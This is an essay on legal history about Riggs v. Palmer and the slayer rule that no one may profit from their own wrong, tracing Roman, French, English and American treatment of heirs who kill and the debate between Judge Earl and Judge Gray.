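# Riggs v. Palmer, slayer rules and the maxim that no one may profit from their own wrong

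## Inheritance by killers before 1889

A slayer rule stops a person who unlawfully kills someone from taking the victim's property. Inheritance law needs one because its ordinary provisions apply when the owner dies and rarely mention how the death came about. Without a slayer rule, an heir who kills the owner still meets the wording of these provisions and inherits. The inheritance is then a literal windfall, which is a benefit that the wording of a rule gives someone in a case its makers did not foresee and would not have wanted.

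In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the best-known American decision on inheritance by killers, New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The Historical Society of the New York Courts, in a piece also titled *Riggs v. Palmer*, calls the case a staple of law school instruction. Roman lawyers had answered the same problem long before. In English law, a harsher rule had obscured it for centuries, and a few nineteenth-century judges had already faced it in disputes over life insurance and widows' rights.

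### Wills, intestacy, equity and maxims

Property passes at death either by will or by intestacy. The Roman jurist Modestinus defined a will, in S. P. Scott's translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), as "the lawful expression of our wishes" about what should happen after death. The person who makes a will is the testator. An owner who leaves no valid will dies intestate, and a statute decides who takes the property, usually the spouse and children first and more distant relatives after them. Statutes also set the formalities that make a will valid and the ways a testator can revoke it. Courts ordinarily carry out a will that meets these requirements without asking whether the beneficiaries deserve their gifts.

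In countries that took their law from England, ownership can also come in two layers. Legal title is ownership as the old common-law courts recognised it. Alongside those courts the Court of Chancery developed equity, a body of law by which judges restrain people from using legal rights unconscionably. Equity leaves the title where it is, but it can oblige the holder to keep the property for someone else's benefit, an arrangement known as a trust. The Tasmanian law lecturer M. F. C. Scott, in *The Effect of Homicide on Property Rights*, gives an example. X stands to inherit if Y dies intestate, and X persuades Y not to make a will by promising to hold the property for Z. When Y dies, the intestacy statute passes the property to X, exactly as written. Equity then makes X hold it for Z. (This is a constructive trust, which some courts later turned against killers.)

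Judges also reasoned from maxims, short statements of principle, often in Latin, that courts cite as grounds for a decision although no legislature enacted them. The no-profit maxim, *nullus commodum capere potest de injuria sua propria*, means that no one can take advantage of his own wrong. It is too broad as a description of the law. Even a thief, as Scott points out, acquires possession of the stolen goods, and courts will protect that possession against a person who has no title at all. Someone who obtains goods by false pretences has a title to them until the person cheated repudiates the contract. So a lawyer who invoked the maxim against a killer still had to explain why it should apply to inheritance and what authority it had to override a statute.

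### Unworthy heirs in Roman and French law

Roman law dealt with killers through a doctrine of unworthiness. An unworthy heir, or *indignus*, inherited in the ordinary way, and the imperial treasury then took the estate from him. Any debts between him and the dead person lapsed when he accepted the estate, since debtor and creditor were now the same person, and he did not get his old claims back when he lost it.

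The emperor Antoninus Pius, who reigned from 138 to 161, ruled on a case very close to the Palmers'. A son still under his father's legal control had poisoned the person who named him heir, and had already accepted the inheritance at his father's direction. Pius gave the estate to the treasury. Killing was one of many grounds for losing an inheritance. Pius also held that a man was unworthy to inherit because his negligence had allowed the woman who made him her heir to die, and heirs who knew of a murder and failed to avenge it lost what they had received. Pius's predecessor, Hadrian, had issued a decree, translated in *The Civil Law*, against people who expected to inherit and who kept out the person the testator had sent for to draw up or change a will.

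Scott explains the doctrine by the presumed intention of the dead person, who would have revoked the gift had he known the facts and had the chance. This explanation fits some of the Roman grounds well. For instance, a beneficiary lost a legacy if mortal hatred had arisen between him and the testator and the testator probably no longer wanted him to have it. The explanation fits the killing cases less well. A court following the victim's wishes would have passed the estate to the victim's other relatives, but the Roman treasury kept it, which looks more like punishment. Both ideas were probably at work, and the choice between them still matters because a rule based on the victim's wishes can send the property to different people than a rule meant to punish the killer.

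The French jurists Jean Domat, in the seventeenth century, and Robert-Joseph Pothier, in the eighteenth, carried the exclusion of killers into the modern civil law, the family of legal systems that descends from Rome. The drafters of the Code Napoléon then put it into article 727, whose original text Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces in the version of April 1803. The article excluded three classes of people from a succession as unworthy:

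- anyone convicted of killing or trying to kill the deceased;
- anyone who had brought a capital charge against the deceased that a court found to be slanderous;
- any adult heir who knew of the deceased's murder and did not report it to the authorities.

The last of these is recognisably the Roman duty to avenge, adapted to a system of public prosecution. Separate articles governed gifts by will and let an interested person demand revocation if the beneficiary had been complicit in the death.

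Article 727 covered failed attempts as well as killings, but it required a conviction, so its wording did not cover a killer who died before trial. Later drafters in the same tradition have closed this gap. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 941. Declaration of unworthiness* (2025) applies both to a successor who has been convicted and to one whom a court has found, without a conviction, to have taken part in an intentional and unjustified killing. France still excludes convicted murderers automatically. According to Service-Public.fr's *Can you inherit if you are at fault with the deceased?* (2024), it does not exclude their descendants, and it allows the deceased, on certain conditions, to let an unworthy heir inherit.

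### Felony forfeiture in England and America

The doctrine of unworthiness entered English church law but never became part of the common law. English judges had less need of it, because a convicted murderer lost nearly everything he owned, wherever it had come from. This happened through attainder, the extinction of a person's civil rights on a sentence of death for treason or felony. The felon's goods went to the Crown by forfeiture, and the Crown could also occupy and strip his land for a year and a day. The land then went by escheat to the lord from whom he held it. Under corruption of blood, as defined in a standard law dictionary cited in *Unworthy Heirs* (Tarnow 1980), the felon could not inherit land from an ancestor, keep the land he had, or pass it on to an heir. His children also could not trace a claim to a grandparent's land through him.

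Scott's more careful account shows that these doctrines only partly solved the problem of the killer who benefits, though Tarnow writes that they solved it. A murderer could not inherit as his victim's heir, but he could take under the victim's will because he kept full capacity to acquire property until he was sentenced. The gift then went to the Crown and the lord, not to the victim's family. Before the sentence, he could collect the income from the land and sell the goods to support himself. Interests under a trust were not subject to escheat, and were subject to forfeiture only for treason, so a beneficiary who murdered a fellow beneficiary did not forfeit the share he gained. In *King's Attorney v. Sands* (1670), Lord Hale assumed that a murdered man's interest under a trust had descended to his only brother, who was also his killer. No one was left who could enforce the trust, and the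 trustee kept the property for himself.

Scott argues that courts in this period were settling contests between the Crown and the felon's family. The victim's family was not a party, and nobody seems to have considered its claim. The old law therefore took property from killers for centuries without producing a principle about what killers may take from their victims, which left later judges little to use. Parliament abolished forfeiture, escheat and corruption of blood for treason and felony in 1870, leaving the question of what killers may take unresolved. An English appeal court did not directly address it until 1892, in *Cleaver's* case, which concerned an insurance policy on the life of a husband whose wife had poisoned him.

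American lawmakers had cut back the old penalties much earlier, largely because they fell on the felon's innocent family. The federal Constitution provides that attainder for treason shall not work corruption of blood, nor forfeiture beyond the offender's lifetime, and many state constitutions contain similar or wider bans. These provisions removed the penalties that had obscured the problem of the murdering heir in England. They also gave the killer an argument, since a court that denied him an inheritance because of his crime could seem to be reviving forfeiture under another name. That argument works only if the property becomes the killer's at the moment of the victim's death, because he cannot forfeit what he never acquired.

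### Life insurance and the implied exception

The nearest English precedent concerned forgery rather than killing. Henry Fauntleroy insured his own life, went bankrupt, and was hanged for forgery. The right to the insurance money had passed to the assignees in his bankruptcy, who claimed it for his creditors. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Lyndhurst, rejected the claim in 1830. He reasoned that an express promise to pay if the insured committed a felony and was executed for it would have been void as contrary to public policy, meaning that courts will not enforce agreements that harm the public. The policy's general words therefore could not require payment in that event either.

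Scott thinks the result is too harsh, since few felons intend to lose their lives by their crimes, and he found no later English decision that directly confirmed it. In America, however, the U.S. Supreme Court (1902) reasoned the same way about a policy on the life of a man who had committed murder, assigned the policy to others, and been hanged.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a killing for insurance money in *New York Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Armstrong* (1886). In December 1877, Benjamin Hunter arranged for John Armstrong of Philadelphia to apply for a $10,000 policy on Armstrong's own life. Armstrong signed the application with the amount blank and a form assigning the policy with the recipient's name blank. Hunter supplied the amount, paid the first premium, and ended up with the policy and the completed assignment. Within six weeks of the policy's issue, someone fractured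 Armstrong's skull at night in a street in Camden, New Jersey. He died two days later. A New Jersey court convicted Hunter of the murder, and the state hanged him.

Armstrong's widow sued for the money as administrator of his estate. The trial judge refused to let the company prove that Hunter had caused the death, reasoning that the assignment had never covered money payable on an early death and that Hunter therefore had no interest to lose. The widow won the full amount, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Stephen Field held that the assignment had covered the death benefit, that only those claiming through Hunter could therefore have a valid claim, and that proof of the murder would defeat it. Field added that even if Hunter had bought the policy honestly, he lost all rights under it by killing Armstrong, and might as well claim "insurance money upon a building that he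 had wilfully fired."

The passage is forceful, but no one was asking the court for money on Hunter's behalf. The victim's widow stood to lose by it and the insurer to gain. The English judges in *Cleaver's* case later handled this better by barring the poisoner and everyone claiming under her, while letting her victim's estate collect.

In *Preston v. Palmer*, an earlier stage of the Palmer litigation decided in January 1887, Judge Judson Landon of the New York Supreme Court (which is not the state's highest court) thought the same reasoning did not apply to a will. An insurance company, he wrote, could not have promised to pay the murderer of the person whose life it insured, because either the parties had never agreed to such a term or they had and the contract was void. "But a will is not a contract," he wrote, and the legislature had not barred murderers from inheriting. Landon knew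 the civil-law rule, and cited Domat, Pothier and the code of Lower Canada, which had copied article 727. He thought these sources counted against Palmer's relatives, because other legislatures had expressly provided for the case and New York's had not.

Lord Lyndhurst's test gives the distinction some support. An insurance clause that expressly promised to pay a murderer would be void, so a court that reads an exception into general wording reaches the same result as it would if the clause were explicit. Courts would ordinarily have to obey an intestacy statute that expressly let murderers inherit, however repugnant it was, because public policy can override private agreements but not legislation. The test therefore gives no reason to read an exception into a statute's general words, and a court would need another reason, such as a view about what the legislators meant. Refusing to enforce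 a contract is also easier than passing over an heir, because the insurer can keep the money until someone shows a good claim to it. An estate has to go to somebody, so a court that passes over the statutory heir must find authority for choosing another. Wills fall between the two cases because a will is a private document, like an insurance policy, but takes effect under a statute.

### A convicted widow's dower

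The clearest American ruling before *Riggs* favoured the wrongdoer. In *Sarah Owens v. James Owens and others* (1888), usually cited as *Owens v. Owens*, a widow in North Carolina claimed dower, the right of a surviving wife to use part of her husband's land for her life. Her husband had been murdered in September 1886 without leaving a will. A jury had convicted her as an accessory before the fact, meaning that she had helped to bring about the murder beforehand, and she was serving a life sentence. His infant children opposed the claim. The trial judge refused it because allowing it would be "to reward crime".

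The North Carolina Supreme Court reversed him. Chief Justice William Smith admitted that the claim was repugnant to natural feeling but allowed it. The statute granted dower without qualification. The legislature had considered which misconduct should deprive a widow of dower, and had named only adultery by a wife who was not living with her husband when he died. Forfeiture for crime was unknown to the state's law, and only the legislature could add a new ground for it. Her imprisonment did not matter either, since she could receive the profits of the land while in prison and might one day be pardoned. Smith also considered whether a child who kills a parent loses a share of the parent's estate, and his answer was broad enough to cover intestacy in general.

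Smith's remaining argument was that he had searched for a decided case and found none, which he called a strong presumption against barring her. This is the weakest part of the opinion. English reports contained almost no such cases, in large part because forfeiture had kept killers from bringing these claims, and Smith had just said that North Carolina had no forfeiture. His point about adultery is better, but it also supports the opposite conclusion. It is hard to believe that anyone in the legislature intended a wife to lose her dower if she left her husband for another man but keep it if she helped to have him killed.

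North Carolina's legislature corrected the result almost at once, in 1889. The amended provision, which the state's Supreme Court quoted in *Higdon v. Higdon* (1934), bars a widow convicted of feloniously killing her husband or, like Sarah Owens, of being an accessory before the fact. New York's legislature had made no such change when Elmer Palmer's case reached that state's highest court the same year.

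## The Palmer murder and the 1889 decision

### The will, the rum and the reformatory

Francis Palmer farmed in St. Lawrence County, in northern New York. On August 13, 1880, according to the statement of facts in *Riggs v. Palmer*, he made a will covering his farm and considerable personal property. He left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs. Riggs and Mrs. Preston, and everything else to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him as a member of the family and knew what the will gave him. Elmer's share was to support his mother, Susan, the widow of Francis's son. If Elmer outlived his grandfather but died under age, unmarried and childless, his share would go to the two daughters.

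Francis, a widower, married a Mrs. Bresee in March 1882. Before the wedding she agreed to give up dower and all other claims on his estate in return for being supported on the farm for life. The marriage therefore did little to reduce Elmer's expected inheritance, but a new will could have taken away nearly all of it, and his grandfather had shown "some intention" of revoking the gifts to him.

In April Francis drank from a bottle of rum that contained strychnine and died suddenly, aged sixty-five. Suspicion soon fell on Elmer, who was sixteen, and in November a jury convicted him of second-degree murder. The Court of Appeals later accepted that he had killed his grandfather both to stop him from changing the will and to get the property sooner. William B. Meyer's *The Great Murdering-Heir Case* (2024) reconstructs the events partly from records of the crime and punishment that legal scholars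 had neglected. In Meyer's view, the evidence left little doubt that Elmer was the poisoner.

The usual sentence for second-degree murder was life in prison. The trial court instead sent Elmer to the recently founded Elmira Reformatory for an indeterminate term. The authorities paroled him in 1886 and discharged him the next year. Meyer also found several legal errors in the trial that would probably have overturned the conviction on appeal. But an appeal was unwise after so light a sentence, presumably because a second conviction could have brought a life term. As a result, no higher criminal court reviewed the conviction, which the judges in the inheritance dispute treated as settled.

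### Two defeats for the daughters

Francis's daughters sued to keep their nephew Elmer from taking the farm. A court had already accepted the will as valid. According to the entry for the case in OpenJurist's *115 N.Y.*, the daughters wanted it annulled only so far as it left property to Elmer. The entry also includes part of an argument, evidently theirs, that Francis's right to make another will was "a sacred one" and that he had the same right to enjoy his property until he died. According to Meyer, their case grew stronger when a leading lawyer happened to take an interest in it.

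The trial court appointed a referee to hear the evidence. He found that Elmer had murdered his grandfather but concluded that he could still inherit. In January 1887, in *Preston v. Palmer*, three judges of the General Term, the appeal bench of the New York Supreme Court, unanimously agreed with the referee. Judge Landon distinguished a will from an insurance contract.

Landon also considered whether Elmer's punishment had taken away his right to inherit. He wrote that the sentence the law had pronounced did not include "incapacity to take under this will". The argument that Elmer was civilly dead, meaning that his sentence had ended his legal rights, did not help the daughters either. Landon doubted that it had, and even if it had, the loss would have begun with the sentence, not on the earlier day when Francis died and the gift took effect. For the same reason, English murderers had once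 been able to take under their victims' wills.

Landon did not defend the result as a good one, and he suggested that the case might prompt lawmakers to bar murderers from inheriting. The legislature had not yet done so, and he wrote that "we cannot declare it."

The daughters appealed again, this time to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, which ruled for them five to two on October 8, 1889. The decision begins at page 506 of volume 115 of the New York Reports, as the Law Reporting Bureau's *Notable Cases* confirms. The Historical Society's piece on the case misprints the page as 56. Counting the referee, six of the eleven people who had ruled on Elmer's claim had ruled for him.

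### What the lawmakers would have answered

Judge Robert Earl, who produced more than 1,000 opinions in his career, wrote for the majority. His colleagues at one time called him "the Dissenter", according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Robert Earl*. He began his opinion in *Riggs v. Palmer* by conceding that the statutes on wills and inheritance, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer.

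Earl then made two arguments for refusing Elmer the farm, joined only by the word "Besides". The interpretive argument is that the statute of wills, properly understood, never gave Elmer anything. The override argument is that the statute may well have given him the farm, but a more fundamental rule stops him from taking it. The two are easy to confuse, and a Minnesota judge in *Wellner v. Eckstein* put both into one sentence when summarising Earl's opinion.

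The interpretive argument runs as follows:

1. The words of the statute cover Elmer's case.
2. A case within the words of a statute is outside the statute unless its makers intended to include it.
3. To find out what they intended about a case they did not provide for, a judge should imagine asking them, and should give the answer that an upright and reasonable lawmaker would have given.
4. Asked whether a man who killed a testator to get his property should have it, the lawmakers would have said no.
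5. The statute therefore does not cover Elmer's case.

Earl took the imagined conversation in the third premise from Bacon's *Abridgment*, an eighteenth-century digest of English law by Matthew Bacon. The Historical Society's *Riggs v. Palmer* mistakenly credits it to the philosopher Francis Bacon. The conversation draws on Aristotle's idea that equity corrects the law where the law's generality makes it defective. In one of Earl's examples, a statute of Bologna severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, but it was held not to apply to a barber who opened a vein there. In another, the English jurist William Blackstone imagined an act of Parliament that let a man try all cases arising in his manor, and said that judges should not read it to let him try his own.

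The fourth premise is the safest, because after the *Owens* decision North Carolina's legislators had just given the answer Earl expected from New York's legislators.

The second premise is much less secure. Legislators use general words so that they do not have to think of every case, and most estates involve some combination of facts that no legislator pictured. If a statute covered only the cases its makers had in mind, it would cover very little. Earl's third premise avoids this result, because the imagined lawmaker would include an ordinary heir in unusual circumstances and exclude Elmer. But the argument then rests on what the legislators would have decided, not on what they did decide. Bacon's test also assumes that the lawmaker is upright and reasonable, so a judge who applies it is unlikely to imagine a lawmaker who disagrees with him.

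This matters less in Elmer's case than in others, since it is hard to imagine an honest lawmaker giving the other answer. But if a son killed his father in a drunken quarrel, with no thought of the estate, reasonable people might disagree about whether he should inherit. A judge applying the test would then do little more than give his own view a legislator's authority. Earl asked about someone who had killed "for the express purpose of getting his property", so the interpretive argument, taken strictly, applies only to killers with that motive.

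Earl's imagined lawmakers could tell him that Elmer should not inherit, but they probably could not have told him much about how to decide the next case. A legislature that wants to exclude killers also has to choose whether to require a conviction, whether to include attempts, and whether the killer's children may inherit in his place. The drafters of the Code Napoléon had settled the first two points in writing.

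Earl's examples make the task look easier than it was. When judges decide that the Bologna statute does not cover the barber, he goes free and the case is over. A court that denies Elmer the farm must still decide who gets it. Another difference helps Earl's argument. A common reason for following a statute's words is that people plan their lives around them and should be able to rely on them, but there was no reason to protect Elmer's plan.

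### The maxim as an override

Earl's other argument does not depend on what anyone in the legislature would have said. All laws and contracts, he wrote, "may be controlled in their operation and effect" by fundamental maxims of the common law. He listed several versions of the no-profit maxim, and the one that fits the case best is that no one may acquire property by his own crime. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

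1. The fundamental maxims of the common law control the operation of every statute, will and contract, unless a statute has displaced them.
2. One of these maxims is that no one may acquire property by his own crime.
3. No statute has displaced it.
4. Elmer would acquire the farm by his crime.
5. Elmer therefore cannot have the farm, even if the statute of wills gives it to him.

This argument is broader than the other in one respect, because it applies to any killer who gains by the killing, whatever his motive. It also needs much more justification, because the idea that unwritten maxims can control statutes is hard to reconcile with the ordinary view that a legislature can change the common law and that judges must then follow the change.

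Earl may have meant by "controlled" only that legislators write with settled principles in mind, and that a court should assume they left those principles in place unless they say otherwise. His remark that statutes have nowhere superseded the maxims suggests this, since it implies that a statute could. But on this reading the maxims hardly override the statute, and Earl is making another claim about what the legislators intended. This claim is better than the one about the imagined conversation, because it gives the legislators a reason for saying nothing.

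Alternatively, Earl may have meant that the maxims outrank statutes. He wrote that they belong to a "universal law administered in all civilized countries". But the authorities he cited do not go that far. Earl quoted a passage from Blackstone, using asterisks to mark an omission in the middle. The omitted lines include Blackstone's warning that if Parliament positively enacts something unreasonable, he knows of no power that can control it. Blackstone allowed judges to set aside only unforeseen side effects of general words. That supports Earl's interpretive argument but counts against the claim that the maxims outrank statutes.

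Earl also relied on *Armstrong*, the insurance case, and on decisions about wills. Courts set aside a will, or part of one, that a beneficiary obtained by fraud or undue influence, and they refuse to carry out provisions that are immoral or against public policy. These cases concern private documents, so they do not show that the maxims can override a statute. In addition, a will obtained by fraud does not express what the testator really wanted, whereas Francis had made his will freely, almost two years before he died.

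Earl tried to close this gap by locating the wrong in the will's taking effect rather than in its making. A will takes effect only when the testator dies, and Elmer, by causing the death, "made it speak". Earl asked how the law could let Elmer keep property he had obtained by killing his grandfather if it would not let him keep property he had forced his grandfather to leave him. The comparison has some force, especially when joined to the daughters' point about their father's right to make another will, because Elmer did interfere with Francis's choice to revoke, though not with his choice to give. Hadrian's decree against heirs who obstructed a new will had dealt with much the same wrong.

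The fourth premise, that Elmer would acquire the farm by his crime, is open to the objection that he would probably have inherited it anyway. He was already the main beneficiary and was almost fifty years younger than his grandfather, so the poison may have brought him only an earlier inheritance. Earl answered that Elmer might have died first or Francis might have changed his will, and that just before the murder Elmer "was not an heir". This seems right as far as it goes. The murder secured an inheritance that Elmer had only hoped for and was in danger of losing. No court could work out what his chance of inheriting had been worth, and since Elmer had made that impossible, it was fair to resolve the doubt against him.

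The two arguments also conflict, as Earl's treatment of the civil-law rule on unworthy heirs shows. He noted that New York's lawmakers knew of the rule and had not copied it. Landon had taken their silence as a reason to let Elmer inherit. Earl instead concluded that this was not a *casus omissus*, a case the lawmakers had left out, because they "evidently supposed" that the common-law maxims would take care of it. But a few pages earlier he had written that they would have provided for such a case if it had been present to their minds. That interpretive argument assumes the lawmakers never thought of heirs who murder, in which case they could not have been relying on the maxims to stop them. Earl offered no evidence that the lawmakers relied on the maxims, and the most likely explanation for their silence is that nobody had considered the matter.

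Earl had to apply the same reasoning to intestacy, because otherwise Elmer could have claimed a share of the estate in his dead father's place even if the gift in the will failed. He held that murder could not make Elmer an heir any more than it could make him a beneficiary under the will. He also refused to follow the *Owens* decision on dower. He wrote that the legislature had provided dower for wives who had "the misfortune to survive" their husbands, not for a woman who helped to bring about her husband's death.

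The court saw no need for a new trial, since the jury at the murder trial and the referee had both found the facts against Elmer. It declared the gift to him ineffective and barred him and the estate's administrator from using any of the property for his benefit. It named the two daughters as the true owners, subject to the charges on the property for the support of Elmer's mother and Francis's widow. It also ordered Elmer to pay the costs in every court.

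### Judge Gray's dissent

Judge John Clinton Gray dissented, and Judge George Danforth joined him. Gray did not find the result he favoured attractive. In the long extracts printed in the Historical Society's *Riggs v. Palmer*, he wrote that he would have liked to accept views "which commend themselves to the conscience", but that the question did not lie "within the domain of conscience" at all. His main argument also goes into steps:

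1. The legislature has prescribed exactly how a testator may make, alter and revoke a will.
2. These rules are complete, and courts have no power to add to them on grounds of fairness.
3. Francis made a valid will and never revoked it.
4. No statute takes a gift away from a beneficiary because of his crime.
5. The will therefore takes effect, and Elmer inherits.

The second premise has a good practical basis, since strict formalities keep courts from having to guess what a testator wanted when he cannot give evidence and his survivors often have money at stake. If Francis had told his neighbours that he meant to cut Elmer out of his will, and had then died of a fever before changing it, Elmer would have inherited and few people would have thought it scandalous. Gray could fairly ask why an unexecuted intention should count for more because the death was a murder.

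Earl's best answer is that he had not treated the will as revoked. He left in place its legacies to the daughters and its provision for Elmer's mother, and held only that one beneficiary could not take. Rules for revoking a will, however complete, do not determine who is fit to receive a gift under a will still in force. Gray's fourth premise partly meets this answer, because the legislature had not disqualified killers either. But his argument then rests on the legislature's silence, as Earl's remark about the civil law does, rather than on the detailed revocation rules that made it strong. Those rules are even less relevant to intestacy, where there is no will to revoke.

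Gray's next objection was that the court was being asked to "make another will for the testator", giving the estate to people Francis might not have chosen. Gray had a point about the daughters, since Francis had left them small legacies and given the bulk of his property to Elmer. If Francis had lived to write a new will, he might have favoured his new wife or Elmer's mother. Earl never explained how the property reached the daughters.

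However, the will named the daughters as substitutes for Elmer, which weakens the objection. The clause did not strictly apply, because it depended on Elmer dying early and he had not, but it is still good evidence that Francis wanted the daughters to inherit if Elmer did not. The ordinary rules of inheritance also favoured them, since with Elmer excluded they were apparently the nearest relatives left, and the widow had given up her claims by contract. Letting Elmer inherit also risked defeating Francis's wishes, and it would have favoured the person who, by killing him, had made it impossible to find out what those wishes were.

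Gray's last objection was that denying Elmer the inheritance would add to his punishment. The criminal law had already dealt with Elmer, he wrote, and "we may not say that it was an insufficient punishment." He questioned what right a civil court had to "add to the respondent's penalties by depriving him of property." In his view, public policy required only that the laws be properly executed and the crime punished. He was in substance objecting that the court was reviving forfeiture.

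Earl replied that his view inflicted no punishment on Elmer beyond what the law specified. "It takes from him no property", he wrote, and it held only that Elmer could not acquire property by his crime.

Whether Earl or Gray was right depends on whether the farm ever became Elmer's. Earl's two arguments were meant to settle that question, so his reply gives no further reason to a reader they did not persuade. Gray had the same problem, because he could call the decision a penalty only by assuming that the farm was already Elmer's. The wording of the final judgment did not help Earl, because it stated that Elmer, by reason of the murder, "is deprived of any interest in the estate", which is very close to the language Gray had objected to.

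Another reply open to Earl was that making a wrongdoer give up what he gained is not usually a punishment. He came near it when he observed that a man who takes property by force gets no title to it. A thief who returns a horse is only back where he started, and he may still go to prison for stealing it. This reply would answer Gray even if the will had passed the farm to Elmer. It fits inheritance less well than theft, because Elmer started with a real prospect of getting the farm honestly and ended with none, which left him worse off than if he had done nothing. How much that matters depends again on what the prospect was worth, given that his grandfather was already thinking of changing the will.

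### Meyer's explanation of the vote

Earl's opinion doesn't mention the sentence Elmer received, but Meyer thinks that sentence explains the decision. He argues that the five judges chose the result first and then picked principles to fit it, and he compares their reasoning to a counterfeit coin that had to pass only once. In his account, they bent the law as lawyers of the time generally understood it because they found it intolerable that a murderer who had gone free so quickly should also enjoy what he had killed to get.

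His evidence is circumstantial. Elmer's sentence was unusually light for the crime, and he was free well before the Court of Appeals ruled. The legal objections to the decision were strong by the standards of the day, and most American courts and leading scholars rejected it over the next thirty years, which makes it harder to believe that five experienced judges were simply following accepted doctrine. Meyer also argues that the court dropped its principles once they had done their work, and in 1896 it used its equity powers to deal with a later case of the same kind. (The summary in *Wellner v. Eckstein* describes a later New York decision, *Ellerson v. Westcott*, as approving *Riggs*, so the break was perhaps less clean than this suggests.)

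Gray's dissent offers some support, since a judge has little reason to insist that his court may not call a punishment insufficient unless somebody has said or thought that it was. But the remark also fits a simpler explanation, that Gray was stating the ordinary division of labour between criminal and civil courts. Earl was plainly indignant, and asked "what law, human or divine" would let Elmer enjoy the fruits of his crime. As far as his opinion shows, though, he was angry about the murder and the profit, which a life sentence would not have changed.

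Two further facts count against the thesis. First, the authorities had paroled Elmer in 1886, and the three judges of the General Term ruled unanimously in his favour the following January. If they knew of the parole, it did not persuade them to rule against him. Second, Earl applied the same principle to killers who had been punished severely. Sarah Owens was serving a life sentence when she claimed her dower, and Earl would have refused it to her. He also relied on *Armstrong*, where the state had hanged the murderer. Earl's disagreement with the North Carolina court in *Owens* had no practical consequences, whereas in Elmer's case a farm was at stake. Still, a judge who cared mainly about the leniency of the sentence could easily have distinguished *Owens*, and Earl did not.

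Meyer calls the idea a hypothesis, tests it only as far as the surviving records allow, and leaves readers to judge whether it is right. Elmer's early release probably made some of the judges more willing to look for a way to stop him. It is much harder to establish that it was the decisive reason for each of the five votes, particularly when only one of the five judges explained himself in the opinion.

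The arguments could also be sound whatever the motive was, since a judge who looks for a reason because he dislikes a result may still find a good one. Meyer holds that reasoning unsound in 1889 became valid later, as American law changed. Within a few years, judges in other states began to hear cases about murdering heirs, and most of them agreed with Gray.

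## Rejection by other courts and the constructive trust, 1888–1937

Fifteen months after *Riggs*, Nebraska's highest court followed it. The court then reheard the case and reversed itself in 1894. Most American courts that faced the question over the next thirty years agreed with the later ruling. Nearly all of them considered whether a murderer could become the owner of his victim's property. Meanwhile, a few scholars, and soon the New York court itself, concluded that he could become the owner but that a court could still make him give the property up.

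### Nebraska changes sides

The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Shellenberger v. Ransom* (1891) concerned about 160 acres of land in Otoe County. Maggie and Joseph Shellenberger had inherited it from their mother, subject to their father Leander's right to use it for life. According to the pleadings, Leander murdered Maggie in late April 1886 to get her half. She had no children, so the intestacy statute made her father her heir. After his arrest around May 1, he signed over his interest in the land on May 3 to two lawyers, Frank Ransom and John Watson, to pay for his defence.

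The defence failed and Leander was sentenced to death, but in July 1887 a mob took him from the county jail and hanged him. The lawyers then sued Joseph, who was still a minor, to have the land divided between him and them. Since Leander was dead, he could gain nothing from the case, and the court had to choose between the victim's brother and the men who had defended her killer.

In 1891 the court ruled for the brother. It accepted that the statute, read literally, gave Maggie's half to her father, but held that a murderer could not take it. Chief Justice Cobb relied on *Riggs* and on *Armstrong*, the insurance case, and called their analogies to the Shellenbergers' case "immediate and certain".

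In the Nebraska Supreme Court's second *Shellenberger v. Ransom* opinion (1894), Commissioner Ryan rejected nearly every step of this reasoning. He started with *Armstrong*, where nobody had claimed on the murderer's behalf, so Justice Field's remarks about the murderer were not needed to decide the case. Ryan thought that Judge Earl had misunderstood this in *Riggs* and that the Nebraska court had then copied his mistake. He presented the error as an example of "the dangers attending the use of case law".

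Ryan's main argument was that the intestacy statute was unambiguous, so there was nothing to interpret. Whatever the legislators would have done if they had thought of a case like this one, the question was "what in fact they did". Ryan thought that a court that needed Earl's "rational interpretation" to reach a result was admitting that the statute lacked something the judges thought it should contain. This criticism was fair, because Earl's argument relied on an imaginary conversation.

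Ryan also pointed out that Nebraska's legislature could deal with hard cases when it wanted to. In 1873 it had given the families of people wrongfully killed a right to compensation, even when the killing was a felony. He supposed that a hard case had prompted that statute and thought the Shellenberger case might prompt another. It is an odd example, because a legislature that made killers compensate their victims' families would hardly have wanted those families to lose land to the killers as well.

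Ryan allowed that wills might be different but left the question open. If Francis Palmer had known what Elmer was planning, he would surely have revoked the gift, and a court might plausibly give effect to a revocation that only the murder had prevented. Maggie had no will to revoke, and her father's title had vested the moment she died, whether or not he accepted it. But this distinction would bar a killer named in the victim's will and let him inherit if the victim had never made one. Maggie was a minor and probably could not have made a will.

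### Clear words and legislative policy

An Ohio court had reached the same result two years earlier, in a more combative opinion. Elmer Sharkey of Preble County murdered his mother Caroline in January 1889. He was her only child, and she left no will. He mortgaged her land before the state hanged him in December 1890. His mother's brothers and sisters claimed the land free of the mortgages. Judge Shauck of the Ohio Circuit Court ruled for the lenders in *Deem v. Millikin* (1892).

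Earl had quoted a Latin saying that whoever clings to the letter clings to the bark. Shauck complained that Earl had driven out "the spirit of fearless inquiry" by telling anyone who disagreed what people would say of him. His more serious objection was that Earl had quoted a rule for statutes that remedy some evil, or "mischief". A judge can work out which cases such a statute covers by looking at the evil and the remedy. Shauck wrote that an intestacy statute declares a rule of public policy about who takes the property, and neither recognises a mischief nor provides a remedy.

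This argument has some force, because the Bologna statute had an obvious aim against which a judge could test the barber's case, while the aim of an intestacy statute is harder to state. It may be to send property where most owners would want it to go, in which case letting Elmer Sharkey inherit plainly did not serve it. But the statute also exists to settle quickly and with certainty who inherits when there is no will, and every unwritten exception makes the outcome less certain. Shauck put most weight on certainty. He argued that legislators draft statutes expecting judges to apply settled rules of interpretation, and that when judges ignore those rules, interpretation becomes "legislation in disguise".

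Shauck also had a good reply to Earl's imagined lawmakers. He wrote that the "upright and reasonable men" whom Earl proposed to question were "of course, such men as we are", and supposed they might answer that they did mean to include murderers. They might worry that if a killer cannot inherit, nobody can inherit through him, which would punish his innocent children. The law can avoid this by treating the killer as having died before the victim and letting his children take in his place. But a court would struggle to find that rule in a statute that does not mention killers, which supports Shauck's view that the job belonged to the legislature.

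The decision stood. The Ohio Supreme Court's *Deem v. Milliken* (1895) is a bare affirmance that adopts the lower court's reasoning and adds none.

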